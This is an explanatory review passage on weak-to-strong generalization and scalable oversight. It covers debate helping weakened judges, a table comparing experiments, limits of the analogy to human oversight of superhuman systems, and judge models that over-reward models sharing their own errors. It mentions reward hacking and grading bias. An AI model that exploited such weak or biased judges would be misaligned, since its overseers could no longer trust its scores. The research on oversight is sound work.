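Debate gives the weak supervisor more help. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models debated over several rounds whether an answer to a science question was right. The weak teacher read their final arguments before labelling the answer, and the student trained on those labels. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) continues this line of work.

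*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examined how the judge's ability affects the value of debate by weakening a judge, which could not reason before its verdict and was limited to fewer than 50 words. Its judgements stayed most accurate when one model argued for an answer, an opponent replied and the first model responded. They were less accurate when the opponent had the last word, and least accurate when there was no opponent. The student's accuracy followed the same order. With the ordinary judge, the first model's response to its opponent made no difference in early tests.

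That is encouraging, because overseers need the most help when they are weakest. However, in a debate with one reply, the weakened judge was still much less reliable than the ordinary one. The researchers call the result tentative. Burns and colleagues point out that debate and weak-to-strong training also complement each other, since debate could improve the labels and the student could then generalise beyond them.

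### How the main experiments compare

| Experiment | Other signal available to the student | Size of the gap | Use of correct answers | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, basic method | None | Up to seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute | Training the teacher, developing methods, scoring | Mostly skill; some ethics questions and human preferences |
| Wen and colleagues | No other labels, but scores guided the search for methods | 0.5B to 4B | Training the teacher, repeated scoring | Preferences between chat replies; maths and coding |
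| Ye and colleagues, safety test | None | Smallest GPT-2 to the next size | Training the teacher, scoring | Recognising unsafe requests |
| Lu and Liu, smaller teachers with no more data | Real text | 2 to 12 times the teacher's training compute | Real text in training, tests to choose *α*, scoring | Skill |
| Feng and colleagues | None during transfer, but the teacher had learned from a verifier | 1.5B to as much as 7B | Training the teacher, choosing settings, scoring | Skill |
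| Park and colleagues, main tests | Verifier | Mostly 4B to 8B | Marking the student's answers, scoring | Skill |
| Jin and colleagues | A check on each revised answer during training | 3.8B to 14B and 1.7B to 8B | Filtering critiques, scoring | Skill and following instructions |

The experiments most relevant to new models tend to be the least relevant to human oversight, because the large post-training gains came from training that used a verifier at some stage, and the gaps between teacher and student were small.

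### What carries over to human oversight

The experiments do show that a strong model doesn't have to inherit all of its teacher's mistakes. It now looks too pessimistic to expect that training a pretrained model on flawed labels will mostly reproduce the flaws, at least on tasks the model already represents well, though this was a reasonable expectation before 2023. Yao and colleagues found the same effect in two other families of models once pretraining had gone far enough, and the image test suggests that it isn't limited to language.

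Poor results probably carry over to superhuman systems better than good ones. Pretraining leakage and the difficulty of imitating small models both made the original experiment easier than supervising a superhuman system would be. If students recovered only about 10% of the gap on reward modelling under those conditions, plain training on human preferences probably won't be enough for superhuman systems. But human overseers also have advantages over a small model labelling examples, because they can take their time, consult one another, run experiments and get help from other AI systems.

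The people who started this research have reached different conclusions about it. One co-author of the 2023 paper told Demski that they had stopped working on the method because it sometimes fails. Two others, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, co-wrote Anthropic's 2026 work that used automated researchers.

Burns and colleagues proposed testing the analogy more directly by having young schoolchildren supervise today's strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar. The children would make human mistakes, and adults would still know the right answers. This would test imitation saliency better than another pair of language models would.

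### Why the analogy fits successive models better

A developer training a successor has most of the resources that human overseers of a superhuman system would lack. It can use real text and verifiers alongside the older model, and benchmarks to check whether the older model is helping. Human experts can still judge much of the successor's work. The teacher is a model, as in the experiments, so the developer doesn't have to assume that human errors behave like a model's errors. The developer can also test the older model in a small trial and stop using it if it teaches badly.

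The developer still has to watch for mistakes that the older model and its successor share, because these reduce what one can teach the other and can also distort grading. Goel and colleagues found that every judge model they tested gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%. A developer that uses its older model to grade the successor could get marks that are too high, and should have a person or a model from another family check a sample.

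The developer's advantages also apply mainly to skills with checkable answers. For honesty, or for advice that nobody can evaluate, the developer is already closer to the position of humans overseeing a more capable model. It will move closer still as successors start doing work that its own experts can't judge.
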